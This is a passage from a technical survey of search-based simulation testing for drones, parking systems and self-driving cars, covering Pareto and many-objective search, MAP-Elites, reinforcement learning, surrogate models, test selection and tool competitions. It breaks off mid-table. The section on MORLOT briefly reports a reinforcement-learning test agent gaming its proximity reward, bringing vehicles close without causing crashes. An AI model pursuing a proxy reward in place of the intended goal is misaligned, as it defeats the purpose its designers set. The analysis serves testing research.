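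A Pareto search is also a poor way to map all the conditions under which a system fails. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested an automated parking system as a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. Each test specified the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment when the pedestrian started walking. The two objectives were to minimize the distance between the car and the pedestrian and to maximize the car's speed at the closest point.

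With two objectives, the failures fill an area on a graph of the scores, while the Pareto front is only a line along the edge of that area. A near miss at 0.5 m and 2 m/s is a failure, but the search discards it in favour of one at 0.4 m and 2.5 m/s, even if the two have different causes. In the drone example, the search also discarded C, although its clearance of 1.1 m made it a critical test.

The team measured coverage by running a grid of 15,625 tests, which took about 43 hours, and calculating the distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure a search had found. NSGA-II covered the failures no better than random sampling, even with an extra objective for diversity and new random tests added regularly. The budget probably favoured random sampling. The search space had only three dimensions, which is fewer than most test problems have, so 2,000 runs were equivalent to a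 grid with more than 12 values per dimension.

### One objective for each requirement

Testing a self-driving car can involve many objectives, because the car must stay in its lane, avoid vehicles and pedestrians, obey traffic lights and reach its destination. NSGA-II performs best with two or three objectives, according to *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021). With more objectives, nearly every test ends up on the Pareto front because few tests dominate others, so dominance no longer separates good tests from bad ones. If the scores are independent, one random test beats another on both of two objectives in one case out of four, but on all of six objectives in only one case out of 64.

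Many-objective search treats each requirement as a separate target. For each requirement that no test has yet broken, the algorithm finds the test that comes closest to breaking it and gives that test priority as a parent for new tests. When a test breaks a requirement, the algorithm saves the test in an archive and removes that requirement from the search. MOSA and FITEST, two algorithms for generating test suites, work in roughly this way.

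The method suits long lists of unrelated requirements because a single run can bring the search closer to violating several of them. It also avoids reserving a fixed share of runs for each requirement, which would waste runs on requirements the system never violates. However, it stops working on a requirement after finding one violation, so the archive may contain one crash into a pedestrian at dusk but no information about crashes at noon.

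### Filling a grid with the worst cases

Illumination search aims to show how danger varies across different kinds of test. The best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The tester chooses two or more features, such as the number of bends in a road and the radius of its sharpest bend, and divides their ranges into the cells of a grid. The algorithm runs some random tests and places each in the cell that matches its features. It then picks a saved test, mutates it, runs the new test and finds its cell. The algorithm keeps the new test if the cell is empty or if the new test is more dangerous than the one already there.

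For example, the cell for roads with four bends and a sharpest radius of 20 to 30 m might hold a test in which the car drifted 0.9 m from the lane centre. If a new road in the same cell causes a drift of 1.3 m, it replaces the old one. A road with seven bends that causes a drift of only 0.5 m is also kept if its cell was empty, and mutating it later may produce a dangerous road. DeepHyperion, which Tahereh Zohdinasab and colleagues presented in 2021, applies this idea to driving networks and image classifiers. The finished map shows engineers which combinations of features cause failures.

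The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Two features with ten intervals each give 100 cells, and five give 100,000, far more than most simulation budgets can fill. The features also need to affect how the system behaves, because a grid based on the colour of parked cars would contain many versions of the same crash.

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) describes a simpler way to fill a grid. The generator produced 20,000 candidate maps but simulated only those that would fill a new cell. It filled about 170 of 216 cells, or 80%. With the same computing effort, a random generator simulated 218 maps and covered only 36%, because many of its maps fell into cells already filled. Simulating only maps that fill new cells saves simulations, but it does not search for the most dangerous test in each cell.

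### Changing the scene during the run

The algorithms described so far set the whole test before it starts. Sometimes the dangerous move depends on what the system has just done, as when a car in front brakes at the moment the car behind starts to change lanes. Describing such a test in advance requires a number for every action at every step.

Monte Carlo tree search builds the sequence one decision at a time. Each branch of its tree is a possible action, such as "the pedestrian waits" or "the pedestrian steps out". In each round the algorithm follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds an action, completes the run with random actions and uses the final score to update every branch on the way. To choose between branches, it usually computes:

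average score + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the decision point, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the branch, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose that stepping out has an average score of 0.6 after ten tries and waiting has 0.5 after two. With c = 1, the values are about 1.10 and 1.61, so the algorithm tries waiting again, since two tries are too few to rule it out.

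Tree search works well when there are few distinct actions and the simulator reaches the same state whenever it repeats the same actions. With 17 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 2 × 10¹² sequences, and the search never returns to most branches.

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used tree search in adaptive stress testing, which they introduced in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The goal is to find the most likely way for the system to fail. The tester assigns a probability to each disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of speed. At every step the algorithm receives the logarithm of that probability as a reward, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

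A crash that needs three mildly unusual events, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 0.001. A crash that needs two ordinary events (0.5 each) and a very rare one (0.0001) has a probability of 0.000025, so the first crash gets the higher reward. If the assigned probabilities are realistic, engineers therefore see plausible failures before far-fetched ones. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that Koren and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to extend the method to cars, and that Corso and colleagues added driving knowledge to find more varied failures.

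Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn high rewards. In testing, the agent controls the traffic or the weather, and the reward rises as the system under test gets closer to a failure. MORLOT, introduced in a 2022 paper, combines reinforcement learning with many-objective search. At each step, its agent picks one of 17 small actions, such as pressing the accelerator of the vehicle in front slightly harder, changing a pedestrian's direction or thickening the fog.

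MORLOT uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each action it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward and s′ is the new state. MORLOT sets α, the learning rate, to 0.01 and γ, the weight on future rewards, to 0.9. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 5 and the best estimate in the new state is 10, the new estimate is 2 + 0.01 × (5 + 0.9 × 10 − 2) = 2.12.

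MORLOT keeps a separate table of estimates for each of six requirements. At each step it uses the table for the requirement that had the highest reward in the previous step, among those not yet violated, on the assumption that it is closest to being violated. For most requirements the reward is 1 divided by a distance, with a bonus of one million for a violation. Actions are random at first, and the random share falls to 10% over the first fifth of the budget.

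An agent needs many steps to learn anything, and it may learn a way to earn rewards without causing failures.

### Generative models and language models

A generative model learns what dangerous tests have in common and produces new ones. WOGAN, which Jarkko Peltomäki and colleagues presented in 2022, starts with random tests and trains two models on the results. One learns to generate tests that resemble the most dangerous so far, and the other predicts how dangerous a new test will be. WOGAN generates a batch of candidates, runs the one with the highest predicted danger, adds the result to its data and retrains. The generator is good at producing valid combinations because it learns them from examples, but if the first failures found are all alike, it may keep producing the same kind of test.

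Other generative methods start from ordinary runs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a diffusion model, which creates samples by removing noise step by step. The method trains the model on ordinary runs, then fine-tunes it with a reward for runs that end in new ways.

Testers can also give a language model a crash report or a traffic rule, along with instructions for the simulator's scenario language, and ask it to write a scenario script. A parser rejects scripts with errors, and the simulator runs the rest. The tester then gives the model the score and asks for a harder variant. LeGEND, a 2024 tool by Shuncheng Tang and colleagues, uses language models to turn crash reports into scenario templates and then searches for the exact parameter values.

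That division of labour makes sense. A language model can introduce a new kind of event, such as a load falling from a lorry, which a search over ten fixed numbers cannot do. But the drone failure depended on placing a box within a few metres of the right spot. A text prompt gives a model little basis for choosing that spot, while numerical search can find it from the scores.

### Does guided search beat random sampling?

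Guided search often outperforms random testing. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that a genetic algorithm caused twice as many collisions as random testing in Baidu's Apollo driving software, on the same budget. AmbieGen's result for the ground robot also shows a clear advantage. But several careful comparisons found no advantage.

Kang and colleagues ran random testing and five guided methods for 12 hours each on three systems trained by reinforcement learning: a toy car that must climb a hill, a simulated two-legged robot and a driving agent in CARLA. They repeated each experiment five times. To exclude impossible tests, they counted a failure only if a second, independently trained system passed the same test. The table shows the average number of distinct failures.

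| Method | How it chooses tests | Hill car | Walking robot | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no guidance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | fast mutation of sensitive tests | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | illumination search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | novelty of the situation | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

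Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks and fourth in CARLA. Speed explains much of this. Random testing ran about 627,000 tests of the hill car, or one every 0.07 seconds, so any time spent choosing a test meant fewer tests. CureFuzz had a higher hit rate (1.21% against 0.91%) but ran a seventh as many tests, partly because it had discarded all its starting points within four hours. In CARLA, a test took about 18 seconds, and the diffusion model ran as many tests as random sampling. Sophisticated guidance is therefore easier to justify when simulations are slow.

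The CARLA figures are uncertain, however, because the standard deviations for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz were 55% and 68% of their averages. Finding more failures also did not mean finding more kinds of failure. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by the car's behaviour and found two groups for MDPFuzz, about six for random testing and ten for the diffusion model.

**Weak baselines.** MORLOT's original evaluation tested TransFuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available driving system on the CARLA leaderboard. MORLOT made TransFuser hit another vehicle in all ten sessions on two of the three routes, while random search never did. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that a software setting had caused the difference. By default, random search did not use the simulator's collision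 sensors. It detected collisions from calculated distances, which often stayed just above zero when the vehicles touched.

The difference between MORLOT and random search disappeared with the sensors on. On the left-turn route, MORLOT caused an average of 16.35 violations per four-hour session and random search caused 15.35. Random search had averaged only 5.5 with the sensors off. The pattern was the same on the other two routes.

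Giamattei and colleagues also found two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. Its table stored each state as an exact combination of 19 values, so the agent rarely encountered the same state twice and could not reuse its estimates. The agent also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit roadside objects such as signs, because being near them gave a high reward, but the car never hit one.

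A baseline is informative only if it differs from the guided method in the guidance alone. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), which tests robots by altering their camera images, nearly meets this condition. Its random baseline uses the same mutations, objectives and budget as the guided version, but alters random regions of the image instead of those that most influence the network. The baseline also lacks the archive that the guided version maintains during the search, so a difference in results could come from either change.

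**Misleading rewards.** Giamattei and colleagues next replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar states alike, and gave the agent a single goal, a collision with the vehicle in front. The agent caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. Its reward rose as the two vehicles got closer, so it learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the car under test, which brought them close without a crash. In random search, the steering actions mostly cancelled out, so the front vehicle drove straight on into an obstacle and blocked the lane.

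The choice of fitness function can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) varied one parameter of the fitness function and kept the rest of the search the same. The parameter had an effect in 34 of 39 test problems. In those 34, it changed the share of searches that found a failure by 2 to 62 percentage points, with an average of 24.

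In MORLOT's original evaluation, neither of the genetic algorithms, MOSA and FITEST, beat random search on any route, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right-turn route. Each had to choose all of its actions, up to 2,500, before each run. At about five minutes per simulation, four hours allow 48 runs, or eight generations of six tests, which is too few for a genetic algorithm to learn much about that many actions.

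Random sampling finds many failures when they are common or the search space is small, as it did in the parking study. Guided search helped more in *TESTNAV*, which looks for combinations of disturbances that harm a system's performance while changing its input as little as possible. On a problem with many trade-offs between harm and input change, TESTNAV scored 0.704 on a measure of how early a method finds them all, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for greedy search.

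### Matching the algorithm to the problem

A sensible first step is to run a few dozen random tests. If several fail, random sampling may be enough. If none do, the test that came closest to failing is a good starting point for local search. Testers who need thousands of runs on a slow simulator can use a surrogate model to score most candidate tests. In the table, a scene "reacts" if the algorithm chooses the actions of other actors during the run.

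| Requirements | Cost per run | Need for diversity | Scene reacts? | Algorithm to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Well under a second | Any | No | Random or constrained-random sampling |
| One | Minutes, with fewer than 100 runs | Low | No | Local search with restarts |
| One | Seconds, with thousands of runs | Low | No | Genetic algorithm |
| One to three | Seconds, with thousands of runs | Medium | No | NSGA-II with a minimum danger level |
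| Four or more | Seconds to a minute, with hundreds of runs or more | One failure per requirement | No | Many-objective search |
| One | Seconds, with thousands of runs | High, across known features | No | MAP-Elites |
| One | Minutes, with earlier results to learn from | Medium | No | Generative model |
| One | Seconds, in a repeatable simulator | Low | Yes, with few actions | Monte Carlo tree search |
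| One | Seconds, with thousands of runs | Low | Yes, with many states | Reinforcement learning with a neural network |
| Any number | Any | New kinds of event | Either | Language model for the template, then numerical search |

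## Getting by with fewer simulations

A genetic algorithm may need to score thousands of tests, while a tester with a slow simulator may have time for only a hundred runs. Testers can narrow this gap by using a faster method to choose which tests to run in the full simulator. They usually use a surrogate model, which learns from past runs to predict a new test's score. They can also use a simplified simulator, stop unpromising runs early, or train a classifier to pick from tests they already have. Any of these methods can discard a test that would have exposed a real failure.

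### Searching with a surrogate model

Surrogate-assisted search usually runs in a loop:

1. Simulate a varied set of tests and record their scores.
2. Train a model to predict the score from the numbers that describe a test.
3. Generate many new candidates and predict their scores.
4. Simulate only the most promising ones.
5. Add the results to the training data, retrain the model and return to step 3.

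For example, a drone tester might simulate 200 layouts of boxes, train a model on the resulting clearances, use it to predict the clearance for 10,000 new layouts, and simulate the 20 with the lowest predictions. At three minutes per flight, those 20 simulations take an hour, whereas simulating all 10,000 would take three weeks.

A model does more harm by overestimating safety than by underestimating it. If it predicts a clearance of 0.5 m and the drone keeps 4 m away, the tester wastes one simulation, but the model gains a useful training example. If it predicts 4 m for a layout that would have caused a crash, nobody simulates the layout, so the failure stays hidden and the model never gets the example that would have corrected it.

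*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a taxonomy of these methods and uses it to classify 14 papers. The table lists the main categories, with the number of papers in brackets.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the surrogate is for | Computing scores (8), pointing the search to dangerous regions (3), choosing which tests to keep (3) |
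| When the simulator runs | To check tests that a search on the surrogate produced (7), when several surrogates disagree (4), for every test the surrogate does not reject (3) |
| What the surrogate predicts | The system's behaviour (6), the verdict on a requirement (8) |
| How testers build it | From data, with retraining (12), by hand (2), from data, without retraining (0) |
| What it covers | The whole search space (10), one region (1), both (3) |

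When a surrogate predicts behaviour, such as a drone's path, an exact formula can compute the score from that prediction. Predicting the score directly adds another source of error. ARIsTEO, one of the 14 methods, checks each predicted failure on the original system and refines its surrogate if the failure does not occur there.

A surrogate can also guide a search without replacing any simulations. Nejati and colleagues repeated an earlier study of this kind on an automated parking system, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. After some generations of NSGA-II, their tool trained a decision tree on the results. The tree divided the tests by simple conditions, such as a car speed above a certain value, and the search continued in the groups with the most failures. The tool found 1,733 distinct failures, compared with 639 for plain NSGA-II in the same time. However, two failures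 counted as distinct if they differed in any input value, even if the only difference was that the pedestrian set off a hundredth of a second later. Nejati and colleagues themselves criticise this definition.

### Allowing for prediction errors

In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in poor visibility. They described each test with five numbers: the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. They searched for tests that minimized three scores: the distance between car and pedestrian, the pedestrian's distance from the danger zone in front of the car, and the time to collision.

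The team simulated 1,000 widely spread tests, at about two minutes each, and trained one neural network to predict each score. They used the networks' measured errors to give each prediction a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time.

Their version of NSGA-II skips a simulation only if the test would be too weak to keep even at the best score within the prediction's error margin. Suppose the search uses a single score, a distance where smaller is better, and the ten best tests so far are all below 3 m. If a new test has a predicted distance of 6 m with an error margin of 2 m, its true distance could be as low as 4 m, which is still too high, so the search discards it. If the predicted distance is 4 m, the true distance could be as low as 2 m, so the search simulates the test.

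A true score should beat its optimistic value only 2.5% of the time. But each generation has ten new tests with three predictions each, so if the errors are independent, this happens at least once in about half of all generations. The error does harm only when it makes the search discard a test it should have kept.

With the surrogate, the method needed 7.9 simulations per generation instead of ten. Across 40 searches of 150 minutes each, its average results were better than those of plain NSGA-II, but the difference was not statistically significant. The worst search was much better with the surrogate than without it, which matters to a tester who has time for only one search. The method also beat random search significantly after the first 30 minutes.

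These figures leave out the training runs, which took about 33 hours. At 2.1 simulations saved per generation, the networks would repay their 1,000 training runs after about 480 generations, or roughly 50 searches of that length. The networks also stayed fixed during the search. (Nejati and colleagues list the method among those with retraining, but the 2016 paper leaves that to future work.)

### Retraining during the search

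Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, presented SAMOTA, which retrains its surrogates in every round. They used it to look for scenarios in the CARLA simulator where Pylot, an open-source driving system, violated any of six requirements. Each scenario took five to ten minutes to run.

Each round starts with a global search. For every requirement that no test has yet broken, SAMOTA trains three types of model on all the simulations so far and averages their predictions, giving more weight to models with smaller training errors. If the errors of three models are 1, 1 and 2 m, the weights are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. If the models predict that the car will pass a pedestrian at 2, 4 and 8 m, the combined prediction is 4.25 m. SAMOTA measures uncertainty by the largest difference between any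 two predictions, here 6 m.

A genetic algorithm uses only these predictions to find two tests per requirement, one with the worst predicted violation and one with the most uncertain prediction. SAMOTA then simulates both. Simulating the uncertain test improves the models where their predictions are least certain, which reduces the risk that they keep ruling out a dangerous region where no test has been simulated.

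SAMOTA then runs a local search. For each requirement, it takes the best 20% of the simulated tests, clusters similar ones, and trains a separate model on each cluster. It searches each cluster for a better test and simulates the result. A single model trained on all the best tests performed significantly worse, because tests from distant parts of the search space distorted it.

The team repeated each search 20 times with a two-hour limit. SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations, nearly all of them on the surrogates, while MOSA and FITEST completed about five. SAMOTA found violations of significantly more requirements than MOSA, FITEST or random search. The team expects this lead to shrink if the searches run much longer, since the other algorithms would have time to evolve their tests.

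Starting with 587 earlier simulations helped SAMOTA during the first hour, but the benefit had disappeared after 80 minutes. Those simulations would take 49 to 98 hours to run at five to ten minutes each, so using them makes sense only if they already exist. Without them, SAMOTA was slower than MOSA for the first 40 minutes.

Surrogates work best when a few numbers describe each test. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, the paper on MORLOT, left SAMOTA out of its comparison because the tests were sequences of up to 2,500 actions. The team considered it unrealistic to expect accurate predictions from such long inputs.

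### One network for several drone missions

A surrogate saves more simulations if testers can use it for several tasks, because they don't have to run new training simulations for each one. Shrinah and colleagues trained one network on a single drone mission and reused it on three others without retraining. In this study, mentioned earlier, 42% of the selected tests were critical, compared with about 10% of the random ones.

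The training mission was a straight flight through the middle of the area where boxes may be placed. The team simulated 2,716 random layouts of two boxes and used 80% for training and the rest for validation. The network processes each box's five numbers separately, then combines the results into one predicted clearance.

The team relied on symmetry to reuse the network. A box 12 m along the drone's route and 3 m to its left is in the same relative position whether the route runs north or east. For each straight leg between two waypoints in a new mission, the tool finds the largest rectangle centred on that leg that fits inside the permitted area. It chooses the leg with the largest rectangle, then shifts and rotates the map until that leg lines up with the training route.

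The tool then generates random layouts inside the rectangle. For 100 rounds it keeps those with the smallest predicted clearances. For another 100 rounds it swaps in new layouts if they make the set more varied and have a predicted clearance below 1.5 m. Finally it rotates the selected layouts back into the real mission and simulates them. With 300 simulations per mission, the results were:

| Mission | Times the route crosses the box area | Typical prediction error | Critical tests |
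|---|---|---|---|
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 147 (49%) |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 102 (34%) |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 126 (42%) |

The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was only 0.50 m on the validation data, but on CS5 it was almost as large as the 1.5 m danger threshold.

Shrinah and colleagues attribute the larger errors mainly to the extra crossings. In the network's training flights, the drone passes the boxes once. On CS5, the drone comes back through the area on other legs and may pass closer to a box than on the leg the network evaluated. Its speed and heading at the start of a leg can also differ from those in training.

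Selection probably adds to the error too. Suppose 1,000 layouts all leave 3 m of clearance, and the predictions scatter around that value with a typical error of 0.5 m. The lowest prediction will be about 1.4 m, and the tool will select that layout as critical. Searching for the lowest predictions favours layouts whose clearance the model has underestimated, even on the mission used to train the model.

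Under the drone contest's 2026 scoring, the selected layouts were more varied than those of the other three tools on every mission, but the flights ranked third or fourth for variety. The team suggests that the flights varied little because the boxes stayed in a limited zone around one leg, which reduced their effect on the other legs, and because the selected boxes were fairly small, so the drone needed only slight detours.

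The measure of variety may have encouraged small boxes. It divides the total ground area the boxes cover across all tests by the average box area, and adds a bonus for differences in size. Four 10 m² boxes in separate places score 40 / 10 = 4 before the bonus, while four in the same place score 1. Small boxes overlap less, so they tend to score higher. The measure also does not take the flights into account, so two layouts count as different even if the drone makes the same slight swerve in both.

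### Counting the training runs

The surrogate method took 3,616 simulations, including the training runs, to find 375 critical tests on the three missions. The random generator found 265 in 2,716 simulations, and at that rate it would take about 3,840 to find 375, so the surrogate method saves only about 6% of the simulations.

The gain therefore depends on how much testers reuse the trained network. Random generation needs about 4.3 simulations to find as many critical tests as one simulation selected by the network, so the network makes up for its training simulations after about 830 selected ones. After 3,000, it would have found about 1,250 critical tests using 5,716 simulations, including those used for training, while random generation would need about 12,800. This assumes that the hit rate stays at 42% on further missions. The calculation also leaves out the 265 critical tests in the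 training data, which a tester can keep if the training mission needs testing.

The comparison is rough because the random rate comes from the training mission and the 42% from the other three. Random layouts might cause more close passes on a mission that crosses the area three times, or fewer on one that flies mostly outside it. A direct comparison would need random tests on the same three missions.

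### Simplified simulators and early stopping

Testers can avoid training runs by writing a simplified simulator by hand. AmbieGen uses a route planner this way for the ground robot, and Shrinah and Eder built a simple path simulator for the drone's avoidance software. Nejati and colleagues point out that engineers can include their knowledge of the system in such a model.

The model may omit the cause of a failure. In the two-box trap described earlier, a path simulator without the real planner's bias towards the goal might show the drone flying wide of both boxes, and the tester would discard the layout as safe. Similarly, a route planner gives a low score to a room with a short route, even if the robot gets stuck in a gap along the way.

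Another way to save time is to stop a run once its score can no longer change. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did this in some of their simulations. For example, once a car has passed a pedestrian and the two are moving apart for good, the minimum distance between them can't fall any further. A tester who needs only that distance can stop the run at that point.

Stopping a run because it seems unlikely to end in a failure is riskier. If a drone clears both boxes by 5 m on its way out, a tester might end the flight there and miss a crash on the way back. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, SeqDivFuzz stopped some runs early but found the fewest failures on two of the three systems. That result doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, but it shows that stopping runs early doesn't guarantee finding more failures.

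### Selecting and ordering existing tests

Test selection starts from a collection of tests and tries to run only those likely to fail. It is most useful after a software update, when engineers would otherwise have to repeat the whole collection.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) presents SDC-Scissor, a tool that classifies road tests as safe or unsafe before they run. It computes features from the road alone, such as its length, the number of left and right turns, and the average and sharpest turn angles. Another feature measures how much the road bends by adding up the areas between each segment and the straight line joining its ends. The tool trains several standard classifiers on past results, picks the best, and simulates only the roads that classifier labels unsafe. It can also filter new roads as a generator produces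 them, and retrain as results come in.

A road's features can't fully determine whether a test fails, because the result also depends on the driver. In SDC-Scissor's data, 26% of tests failed with a cautious setting of the simulator's built-in driver, 45% with a moderate one and 96% with a reckless one, although the sets of roads also differed. A software update can also change how a car drives, so a classifier trained on the old version may reject roads on which the new version fails.

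In a 2026 study, Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues combined SDC-Scissor's road features with recordings of how the car drove. They applied instance space analysis, which places tests on a two-dimensional map that separates failing from passing tests as clearly as possible. The method reduced 200 features to ten, five for the road and five for the driving. Failures were common on roads with a long straight followed by a sharp bend, where the car built up speed and then had to steer abruptly.

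They then trained classifiers on 4,897 tests and checked them on about 1,200 others. Using only the road features, the best overall classifier caught 86.9% of the failing tests, and 91.1% of the tests it flagged failed. Adding the driving features raised these figures to 91.5% and 95.8%. But driving features such as the variation in steering exist only after a test has run, so the higher figures don't apply to choosing new tests. After an update, engineers could use recordings from the old version to choose tests, but they did not test this in the study.

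Half of the tests in the study were failures by design, and a classifier's flags are less reliable when failures are rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tests would fail and the classifier's error rates stay the same. It would flag about 43 of the 50 failing tests and 81 of the 950 passing ones, so only about 35% of the flagged tests would fail. The tester would run 124 tests instead of 1,000 but miss about seven failures. These would be on roads the classifier predicts are safe, which engineers might therefore also consider harmless.

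A classifier may also learn some patterns that are specific to the test generator. In the 2026 data, short roads failed more often, and length correlated more strongly with the outcome than any other selected feature (−0.71). Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues note that length does not directly affect how the car drives. SDC-Scissor's evaluation included a baseline that ran the longest roads first, on the opposite assumption that a longer road offers more chances to fail. A classifier that relies on length may therefore do badly on roads from a different generator.

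Ordering the tests is safer than discarding some of them. If engineers run the most suspicious roads first and have time to finish the list, they find the same failures, only sooner. If time runs out, the tests at the end of the list are never run, just as if a classifier had rejected them.

Testers can estimate what a screening method misses by simulating a random sample of the tests it rejects. If none of 100 sampled tests fails, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the rejected tests would fail. If the method rejected 10,000 drone layouts, up to about 300 of them could still fail. Shrinah and colleagues simulated only the layouts their network selected, so their results don't show how many critical layouts it rejected.

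## Testing self-driving cars

Search-based studies of self-driving cars differ mainly in what the search algorithm can change. In the simplest studies, it changes only the shape of the road. In others, it controls pedestrians and surrounding traffic, and in some recent ones it also generates the images that the car's cameras would capture. The software under test ranges from a simulator's built-in driver to commercial driver-assistance features and end-to-end neural networks.

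### Changing the road

Alessio Gambi and colleagues presented AsFault in *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (2019). The tool uses a technique from video games, in which programs build new levels automatically. AsFault builds networks of roads, has the car drive a route through each one, and scores the network by how far the car strays from the lane centre. An evolutionary search then recombines and alters the roads. In tests on two driving systems, AsFault caused up to twice as many lane departures as random generation.

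Counting lane departures doesn't show whether a competent system should have coped with the roads. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) addresses this problem with DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of nearly identical roads where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. Each pair marks a point on the boundary between passing and failing. For a good system, this boundary should lie among roads that no engineer would build.

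They tried this on two versions of a network that steers from camera images at up to 15 mph (24 km/h). One version had learned from an autopilot's driving on 30 varied roads, the other from its driving on a single road that wound regularly from side to side. Each search started from 12 roads the network could handle and ran for 100 generations, and they repeated it ten times. They then checked the roads where the car failed against American highway guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet (14.3 m) at that speed.

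| Network | Failing roads at the boundary | Roads that met the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| Trained on one winding road | 229 | 56 |

The better network failed on only one road that met the guidelines, and that road was within the limit by just 11 cm. Across all the generated roads, the poorer network had about 1.6 times as many failures as the better one, but it had 56 times as many on roads that an engineer might build. Even for the poorer network, three-quarters of the failing roads were too sharp to meet the guidelines, so a raw failure count from a road generator can be badly misleading.

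Riccio and Tonella also asked people to compare 100 pairs of roads, one from each network's boundary. Two people judged each pair. For 79 pairs, both thought the poorer network's road was easier to drive, and for nine, both chose the other road. The average distance of the failing roads from a straight road separated the networks less clearly (57.2 against 55.6, which was not a statistically significant difference).

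### The lane-keeping competition

Researchers have compared road generators under the same conditions in a series of contests. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the third edition, in which six tools had three hours per run to make a car leave its lane. The organizers ran each tool six times on BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in driver, and five times on DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images.

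BeamNG.AI knows the shape of the whole road in advance and drove at up to 70 km/h, while DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 km/h. A BeamNG.AI run counted as a failure if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane, but the threshold for DAVE-2 was 10%, so the two drivers' failure counts are not comparable.

The organizers ranked the tools by how varied their failures were. They described the 30 m before and after each failure by four features: the number of directions the road covered, its sharpest curvature, the variation in steering angle and the car's average position in the lane. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives a grid of 10,000 cells. A run's score was the number of cells it filled with failures, divided by the number filled by any tool in any run. A tool's final score was the sum of its average scores for the two drivers.

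| Tool | Roads, BeamNG.AI | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Roads, DAVE-2 | Failures, DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 278 | 43.3 | 134 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 323 | 30.3 | 184 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 736 | 22.8 | 530 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 295 | 13.5 | 161 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 224 | 1.8 | 104 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 429 | 0.8 | 232 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

The winner, CRAG, builds roads from combinations of segment lengths and curvatures. About 16% of its roads made BeamNG.AI fail, compared with 3% for WOGAN. WOGAN generated by far the most roads, but nearly half of them were invalid. RIGAA, which came second, combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search.

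An average CRAG run filled only about 11% of the cells that all the tools filled together, so three hours with the best tool missed most of the kinds of failure found in the contest. The results rank the tools but don't show how much guidance helped any of them, because the organizers didn't include a random generator.

Later editions of the contest moved from generating roads to managing existing tests. In 2025, tools had to select tests from a collection. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with five tools, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes its sister event, which had one.

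In 2026 the tools had to put tests in order so that failures appeared early. The main measure was the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

Here n is the number of tests and m the number that fail. If two of ten tests fail and a tool puts them first and third, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If the tool puts them eighth and tenth, the score is 0.15. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

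*ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) compared four new tools with a random order and with ITEP4SDC, the only entrant in that year's sister event.

| Tool | Average APFD | Simulated time to first failure | Test suites it managed to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 52 s | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 55 s | 14% |
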